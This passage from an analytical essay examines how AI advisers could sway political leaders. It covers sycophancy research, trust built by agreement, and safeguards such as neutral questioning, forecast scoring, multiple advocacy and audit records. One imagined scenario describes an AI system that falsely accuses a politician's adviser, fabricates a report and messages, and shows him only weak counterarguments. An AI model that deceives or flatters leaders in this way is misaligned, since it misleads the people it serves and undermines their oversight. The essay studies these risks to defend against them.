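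Later work supports the general idea, with important limits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They measured how often the models produced five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product, before and after training. The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

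Some of those increases were small in absolute terms. The largest percentage increase, a 189% rise in disinformation, took one model from 1.7% of its social media posts to 4.8%. In the other model, disinformation on social media fell. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who 56% of the time preferred the product descriptions written after training. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, but because the models were addressing audiences, it doesn't show that a model will learn to change what one client wants.

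Companies also have reasons not to train directly on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved a chatbot already in public use, reports that predictions of users' thumbs-up ratings made a poor training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on these predictions could learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers, which still lets approval influence which answers the model learns from.

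Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more typical reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement, for example by deciding a moral question for them. They then generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the rate of such behaviour. An ordinary reward model may therefore neither encourage a system to take over its users' decisions nor prevent it from doing so.

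In the same study, users gave much lower ratings than average to conversations in which they had apparently acted against their own values, but higher ratings than average to those in which they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed. A ministry that tuned its assistant on the minister's ratings might therefore reduce the advice she came to regret but reinforce her false beliefs about the strait.

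### When the leader already disagrees

All these routes work best where a leader's own view is weak or missing. If the minister firmly opposes sending the frigate, the system has to win an argument with her. A natural objection to the whole claim is that a pure flatterer can't do that, because it would need a record of being right when it disagreed, and it has never disagreed.

The objection has a simple mathematical form. Let θ be how sure the minister is of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and let a be the chance that she thinks the system has of answering such a question correctly. If they disagree, and each reached an answer independently, the odds that the system is the one who is right are

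(1 − θ)a / θ(1 − a).

When a leader and the system disagree, she should give way only if she thinks it is more reliable than she is on that question. A flatterer that repeats her answers has the same record as she does, so if she keeps score honestly, she will never find it more reliable than herself. If she has no view, she should follow any adviser that she thinks does better than a coin toss.

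But a leader can overrate a flatterer if she counts its agreement as evidence. The minister who had never thought of yes-men gave a new system a 70% chance of being right, and raised this to 85% after it agreed with her five times. Suppose she is 80% sure of something and the system disagrees for the first time. When it was new, she would have kept her own answer. After the five agreements, her estimates imply a 59% chance that the system is right, so she gives way. The system changed her decision just by having agreed with her before, because she never checked whether those five answers were correct or independent of her own.

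A system that always agreed with leaders would never use this advantage. The risk comes from one that agrees on most things but has a slant on a few, or from a new version that inherits the reputation of an agreeable earlier version.

### Conformity and competence

Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958) offers a social psychology theory of how people earn the right to disagree. A member who meets the group's expectations early on and shows competence builds up goodwill, which Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. The more credit members have, the further they can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes them. Each departure uses up some credit, and a member who runs out is no longer part of the group. Hollander used this theory to explain why leaders seem both to follow their group's norms and to change them, arguing that they do so at different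 times.

Hollander argued that group members gain influence through both conformity and competence. He tested this in a 1960 experiment by planting a group member who was usually right at the group's task. The member's influence grew over the trials, and he had more of it if he followed the group's procedures at first than if he broke them from the start. This is evidence that conformity helps a competent adviser gain influence, but the experiment did not test a flatterer, who conforms without being competent.

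Hollander also thought that people with high status have more freedom to break the rules that apply to everyone, but less to neglect the duties of their own role. A leader whose group expects new ideas may lose status by sticking to familiar ones. If a minister expects her adviser to warn her, an adviser that always agrees instead could lose credit with her.

People can also gain influence without conforming first. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* describes a 1969 experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, in which groups of six judged the colour of 36 blue slides. Two members of each group were actors who called every slide green. The real participants said "green" in 8.4% of their answers, and 32% of them said it at least once. When the actors called only 24 of the slides green, the real participants said "green" in 1.25% of their answers.

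The actors had only a small effect on how participants described slides that were plainly blue. But when participants later judged ambiguous blue-green slides on their own, they tended to call them green, especially if their actors had been consistent. Similarly, a system that steadily favoured force might never persuade the minister in clear cases but still affect how she sees an unclear one. A model that gives different answers each time she asks would influence her less in this way.

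Both theories concern groups of people who are roughly equal, but the minister can switch her adviser off, and nobody else has to approve of it. Hollander's distinction still helps explain what an AI system could do. The system can conform by accepting her goals, adopting her tone and respecting her rank, and show competence by being right about facts. An adviser like that could be both agreeable and persuasive, and much of its agreement would not be sycophantic.

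### The politician who learned to listen

In an imagined scenario from 2026, an AI system raises concerns about an infrastructure bill, and a busy politician dismisses them. His state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and his approval rating collapses. After the system spends hours helping him limit the damage, he decides that he should listen when it objects.

Later the system falsely tells the politician that one of his long-standing advisers is secretly undermining him. Over the next month the evidence seems to mount. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record on foreign policy, and angry messages arrive from constituents. AI has fabricated the report and some of the messages. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the system shows him the weakest ones. He still has doubts, but the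 system is the most capable adviser he has.

This scenario mostly supports the objection. The politician defers to the system because it was right about the bill when he was wrong, which flattery could not have shown him. Its agreeableness matters less, though its helpful tone and the hours of help after the disaster may have made it easier for him to accept that he had been wrong, much as early conformity helped Hollander's competent group member.

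He may also be learning too much from one painful episode. Suppose he was 80% sure the bill was sound, and thought the system was equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only half the time. The more accurate system would have had an 18% chance of correctly objecting to the bill, and the less accurate one a 10% chance. After the episode, he should therefore raise the probability that the system is the more accurate kind from 50% to 64%, and expect it to be right about 76% of the time. That is not enough to overrule him on another question where he is 80% sure. This problem doesn't arise in the scenario, because there the system has often been right in other surprising ways.

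One critic of the scenario compares AI systems to human technical advisers. Experts have long advised politicians, and many have biases, such as exaggerating the threats their field studies. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, which causes problems but has not destroyed democracies. The critic expects much the same from AI unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer to it on almost everything. He also expects developers to control what their systems say on the largest questions.

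The scenario's author replies that an AI system would combine the jobs of a trusted expert and an executive assistant. A biased expert reaches only a few politicians, who also hear from rival experts and still mostly decide for themselves whom to believe. An AI system could advise many leaders at once and also summarise the documents and conversations they would use to check its advice. The author has in mind systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. The critic accepts that leaders would be greatly tempted to defer to systems that capable, but thinks they would do so because the systems were competent, not because they were especially persuasive.

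The reply is most convincing about summaries. A biased general can exaggerate a threat, but he does not also choose which of the finance ministry's objections the minister reads. The reply is less convincing if leaders use several systems from different companies, since these might contradict one another as rival experts do. The author doubts that they would do this reliably, because AI systems might work together or have no opportunity to expose each other. The critic's comparison also sets a high bar for harm. A patrol boat, a trawler and one wrongly sent frigate might be enough to start a war, and human advisers can help to start one without destroying a democracy.

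Neither side of this debate gives flattery much of a role. If an adviser's competence makes a leader change her mind about a question she has already decided, the most dangerous adviser would be one that is usually right but has a bias she doesn't know about. Agreeing with her would matter mainly early on, by keeping her using the system long enough for it to build a record of being right. Agreement alone could influence her only on questions where she had no firm view, or if she had mistaken it for accuracy.

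## Which leaders are most exposed, and what could interrupt the path?

An adviser that is usually right but has a hidden bias is most dangerous where one person can act on its advice and nobody finds the mistake in time. Harari thinks this describes dictatorships much better than democracies.

### One person to persuade

Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre and one person decides, so whoever controls that person controls the state. He says sultans and Chinese emperors had concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who knew how to manipulate them. He told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that learning to manipulate a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he contrasts this with democracy, where an AI that manipulated an American president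 might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, companies and campaign groups.

Harari notes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. The assassinations show that rulers were open to betrayal, which is a different danger from having someone steer their decisions. The courtiers who did steer rulers also had rivals with good reason to expose them, whereas an AI system that a ruler consults alone may have no such rivals.

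An autocrat's paranoia could also protect him. Harari advises such rulers not to rush to embrace AI, because they most fear a subordinate they cannot control. But a ruler who prefers loyal aides to able ones loses that protection if he sees an AI system as the one adviser without ambitions. If he distrusts foreign companies and has a system built at home, its engineers would have strong reasons to make it please him, so it might be more sycophantic than any on the market.

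Democratic checks work best against a slow seizure of power, because a leader can use force before any court or legislature meets. Trump ordered the capture of Maduro without consulting Congress, according to House Democrats. No evidence shows that Grok decided the matter, but if it had, Congress and the courts would have had little chance to intervene first. Harari also accepts that checks can fail, since a government that controls the courts and the media can turn elections into a ritual.

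How exposed a leader is therefore depends on the decision as well as the regime. The table compares three kinds of leader, including the personalist ruler, who holds power personally rather than through a party or parliament.

| Leader | Who else must agree | When mistakes become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist ruler | Nobody formally, though officers must carry out his orders | Often late, because subordinates are afraid to report them |
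| Prime minister with a cabinet | Colleagues who can object or resign, but fewer of them in an emergency | Within days if the decision is public, perhaps after years if it is secret |
| Company chief executive | The board on large decisions, few people on daily ones | Often within a few quarters, in the accounts |

Requiring more people to agree helps only if they judge independently. Suppose three ministers must all approve a bad proposal, and each would let it through 40% of the time. If they judge independently, it will pass only 6.4% of the time. But if they all accept a favourable briefing from the same AI system half the time, and judge independently otherwise, it will pass about 53% of the time. A cabinet that shares one assistant can therefore be almost as exposed as a single ruler.

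Seeing a mistake also helps only if someone can act on it. The flattered chief executives in the American survey heard about poor results as often as others did, yet they were slower to change strategy. Their boards could at least dismiss them, but a personalist ruler has no board, which makes him the most exposed of the three on both counts.

### Testing for agreement

The path begins with training that rewards agreement. A government cannot easily inspect a company's training, but it can test the result by asking a system the same question on behalf of users who want different answers. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a score for this that does not require a correct answer, so it could work for a minister's plans. The tester asks yes-or-no questions, sometimes hinting that the answer is yes and sometimes that it is no. The score is essentially

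S = log₁₀(P(yes, after a hint of yes) / P(yes, after a hint of no)).

A score of 0 means the user's hints make no difference, and a score of 1 means the model is ten times as likely to answer yes when the user hints at yes as when the user hints at no. If a system advised 80% of the ministers who favoured sending the frigate to send it, and gave the same advice to 40% of those who did not, its score would be 0.3. The six models that Bhalla and Gligorić tested mostly scored above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on contested debate questions, so a model can also lean against its user's view.

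Testers should vary the user's tone and wording as well as the user's title, because a confident tone or the word "we" swayed models more than a title did in tests by Seo and colleagues. The stakes mattered little, with accuracy differing by at most 4 points between users who said the answer was for a very important project and users who said they were just curious. A minister should not assume that a system will be harder to sway because her question concerns a warship.

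Tests for sycophancy can miss it, because a model can pass a familiar test and fail a slightly different one. For *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as which job offer to accept. He asked about both options each time so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When the user named a choice and added "right?", OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often than it did with a neutral question, while the recent GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. A tester who used only that wording would conclude that newer models had overcome sycophancy. But when users said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models.

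An average rate of sycophancy can also hide a higher rate on the subject that matters. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic reports sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about naval crises are so rare that sycophancy in them would hardly affect such an average. If a test finds sycophancy, the developer can penalise agreement in training, but only where it knows that the agreement is unwarranted.

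### Asking without revealing the preferred answer

Leaders choose agreeable systems, and they also draw agreement out of the systems they have by showing which answer they want. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into ten statements that expressed a view with varying certainty. They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models grade the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Scores were highest when users said they were convinced.

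Rewriting a statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model received only the question. A ministry could do the same by having an aide or a program remove the minister's opinion from everything she asks.

Bhalla and Gligorić also found that simply telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some models worse. They had more success giving models ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 had been about 25 times as likely to say yes when a user who sounded certain hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no. The examples reduced this difference to almost nothing, lowering the model's score from 1.40 to 0.02.

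It is less clear whether a leader should sound sure or unsure. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users expressed more certainty, but Parikh found that models agreed 27 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of Parikh's result may reflect what the words mean, since a model can accept that either of two options might be better. Newer models also seem to resist the word "right?" itself, since they agree readily when users state the same preference without it. Neither tone is reliably safe, so it is better for a leader to leave the preference out.

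The wording of a question can make a yes more likely even when it reveals no preference. When Parikh's users asked whether one option was better, models said yes 48% of the time. That fell to 31% when users named both options first, and rose to 71% when they asked "Should I go with" one of them. Users asked about each of the two alternatives, so models must often have approved of both. A minister who asks "Should I send the frigate?" could get a yes, but she might also have got one if she had asked whether to keep it in port. It would be safer to ask for the case for each option and a comparison.

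Asking neutrally is an easy safeguard with good evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from simple cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* study used single artificial messages about subjects such as hobbies and health. A system that has stored a year of the minister's opinions, or learned them from her speeches, may still be able to predict the answer she wants, however neutrally she asks. Neutral wording also doesn't remove any slant of the system's own.

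A leader who dislikes disagreement can undo all of this. In experiments, most people preferred an ordinary, fairly agreeable chatbot to an objective one, though most did not prefer a heavily sycophantic one. Leaders have more ways to get what they like than those volunteers did. A minister could tell the system to be supportive, let it build a profile of her, have it tuned on her ratings or buy another product. To prevent this, someone else would have to control the settings. A cabinet office could do that for a minister, and a board for a chief executive, but nobody could do it for a personalist ruler without his consent.

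### Scoring past forecasts

Agreement can gain a system credibility because a leader has no better measure of its accuracy. Forecasts provide one. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the system gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the system says there is an 80% chance that the neighbouring navy will withdraw within a week. It scores 0.04 if the navy withdraws and 0.64 if it stays. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

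Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, scored GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, where lower is better, while the site's human forecasters together scored 0.084. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that scoring can reveal a consistent bias as well as inaccuracy.

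The study's scores may also be misleading, because some questions had been settled before the models' training ended and the models may already have known the answers. When Spiro removed the most suspicious cases, the models' scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, barely better than always saying 50%. A ministry should therefore count only forecasts recorded before the event. It should also record the minister's own forecast before she sees the system's, since otherwise a system that copies her will get credit for her judgement.

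Slight evidence suggests that people who track the accuracy of their forecasts resist the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but growing evidence for the true outcome explained about all of that movement. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence from the models, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

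Scoring is slow, though. An adviser who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 questions right, and 18 is the expected score of an adviser who is right 90% of the time. A minister may need far more than 20 settled questions to tell the two apart, and an update to the system may make its earlier results irrelevant. She also cannot score a recommendation directly. If she sends the frigate and shots follow, nobody will know what would have happened if she had kept it in port. The system can attach forecasts to each course, but she can check only the forecasts for the course she takes.

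### Keeping people who disagree

A leader becomes dependent partly because her other advisers drift away, so one remedy is to make their disagreement a required part of the process. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that advocates from different parts of the organisation argue for different policies before the leader, while a manager keeps the debate structured and balanced. Without a manager, the best-informed or best-connected department might simply win. George gave this job to the president's national security assistant, who would look for faults in the process and make sure each side had the resources to argue its case. To stay neutral, the assistant should not also advise the president on policy.

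The evidence comes from case studies of American presidents rather than experiments. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of thirty years of work, concludes that such practices helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments applied them too unevenly for a clear evaluation. McGeorge Bundy ran an open process for John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. By contrast, *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski turned from a broker into an advocate, in cases that included the fall of the Shah of Iran.

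An adviser can sometimes serve as an honest broker and also promote policy ideas. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014) finds that Stephen Hadley did both during the 2006 review of the Iraq War, and that his work as an honest broker improved the review. He could do both mainly because others saw him as a credible agent of the president.

George's rule applies directly to AI. A system that summarises the staff's arguments for a minister and also recommends a policy is both broker and advocate, and the staff may not see how it has summarised their arguments. A ministry that followed George would use different systems for the two jobs, or give one job to a person.

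The method depends on a leader who wants it, and Bundy had an uncomfortable relationship with Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. It is also slow, so the minister cannot convene the foreign, finance and naval staffs for a structured debate on the night of the collision. She could have held one months earlier about what to do if a patrol boat hit a trawler, which would also have kept her staff familiar with her thinking.

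### Buying from several providers

If one system has a slant, a second might expose it. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. For n advisers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of how many independent advisers they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With no correlation, three advisers count as three. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, hardly better than their individual average of 92%. When the researchers combined six leading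 models with five weaker open ones, the eleven were worth 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three.

Other studies found similar results with other models and tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Panels of people were worth about twice as many. The three forecasting models in Spiro's study had an error correlation of 0.77, which makes them worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

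Running one model many times adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. If a ministry had one model play the hawk, the dove and the lawyer, the three sets of arguments would probably not reflect three independent judgements.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how a leader who accepts the majority answer from several AI models could miss a correct answer that fewer models gave. The majority answer from 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but someone who did not know the law could not have told which one.

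Not everyone accepts that models share blind spots. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reports that much of the correlation between models' errors disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. Two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam without thinking alike. But if all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions it affects will also look hard, so Jo and colleagues cannot say which explanation is right. When Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of weaker open models, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one of their two sets of questions and fell slightly on the other. Whichever explanation is right, several systems are likely to be wrong together on the questions where the minister most needs help.

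Disagreement between systems is still useful as a warning. In Kohli's study, the majority answer was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% of the time when at least one disagreed. Consulting several systems may also be better for exposing a slant than for correcting errors, because models have differed widely in how readily they recommend force. If one system recommends sending the frigate and another recommends waiting, the minister at least learns that the question is open.

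But a leader who wants agreement can ask several AI systems until one agrees. If three systems each endorse a plan 60% of the time and judge independently, the chance that at least one will endorse it is 94%. The more independent the systems are, the easier it is to find one that agrees. Someone other than the leader should therefore put the question to all of them and show her every answer.

### Keeping prompts and answers

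Records make it possible to detect steering afterwards. An auditor could check whether the minister's questions revealed her preference, then ask the system the same questions reworded to suggest the opposite preference. The auditor could also look for a slant across many answers that no single answer would show. In the invented example, the system endorsed 45 of a minister's 50 forceful ideas and 30 of her 50 restrained ones. If it were equally likely to endorse either kind, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand such records. The auditor would still have to judge whether the forceful ideas were simply better.

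No published case shows that such records have changed a leader's decision. They can also be hard to obtain, as the dispute over the White House's chatbot records shows, and a leader can keep conversations out of them by using a private account. Even complete records lose some of their value once the company withdraws the model, because nobody can then repeat the questions. Within about three months, companies withdrew three of Parikh's 106 models before he could finish testing them. A ministry could reduce this problem by testing the system regularly while it is still in use. An audit would come too late to help in the case of the frigate, but it might prevent the next mistake.

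### Honest systems and influence

Most of these safeguards aim to make a system's advice more honest or accurate, and if they succeed, the system may gain influence. In the earlier example, a leader gave a chatbot's view a weight of 20% but moved only 4% of the way towards it in one conversation, because the chatbot mostly agreed with her. If the chatbot stops adapting to her, she moves the full 20%. If she then sees its excellent forecasting record and doubles the weight, she moves 40%, ten times as far as she did when it mostly agreed with her.

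That is an improvement if the system is right, and a leader who ignored a proven adviser would be making a mistake. But although honesty removes the flattery, it does not limit the system's influence. A good record on a hundred questions does not rule out a slant on a new kind of question, and a leader who trusts that record would follow the slant further.

Limits on influence have to come from the rules for making the decision. A government could require a second person to approve any use of force, and require that person to write down a judgement before reading the system's advice. This would work even if the system were honest and the leader trusted it, but its advice was wrong. It would also take time, and sometimes a delay could be more dangerous than acting on bad advice. A personalist ruler could abolish the rule whenever it got in his way.
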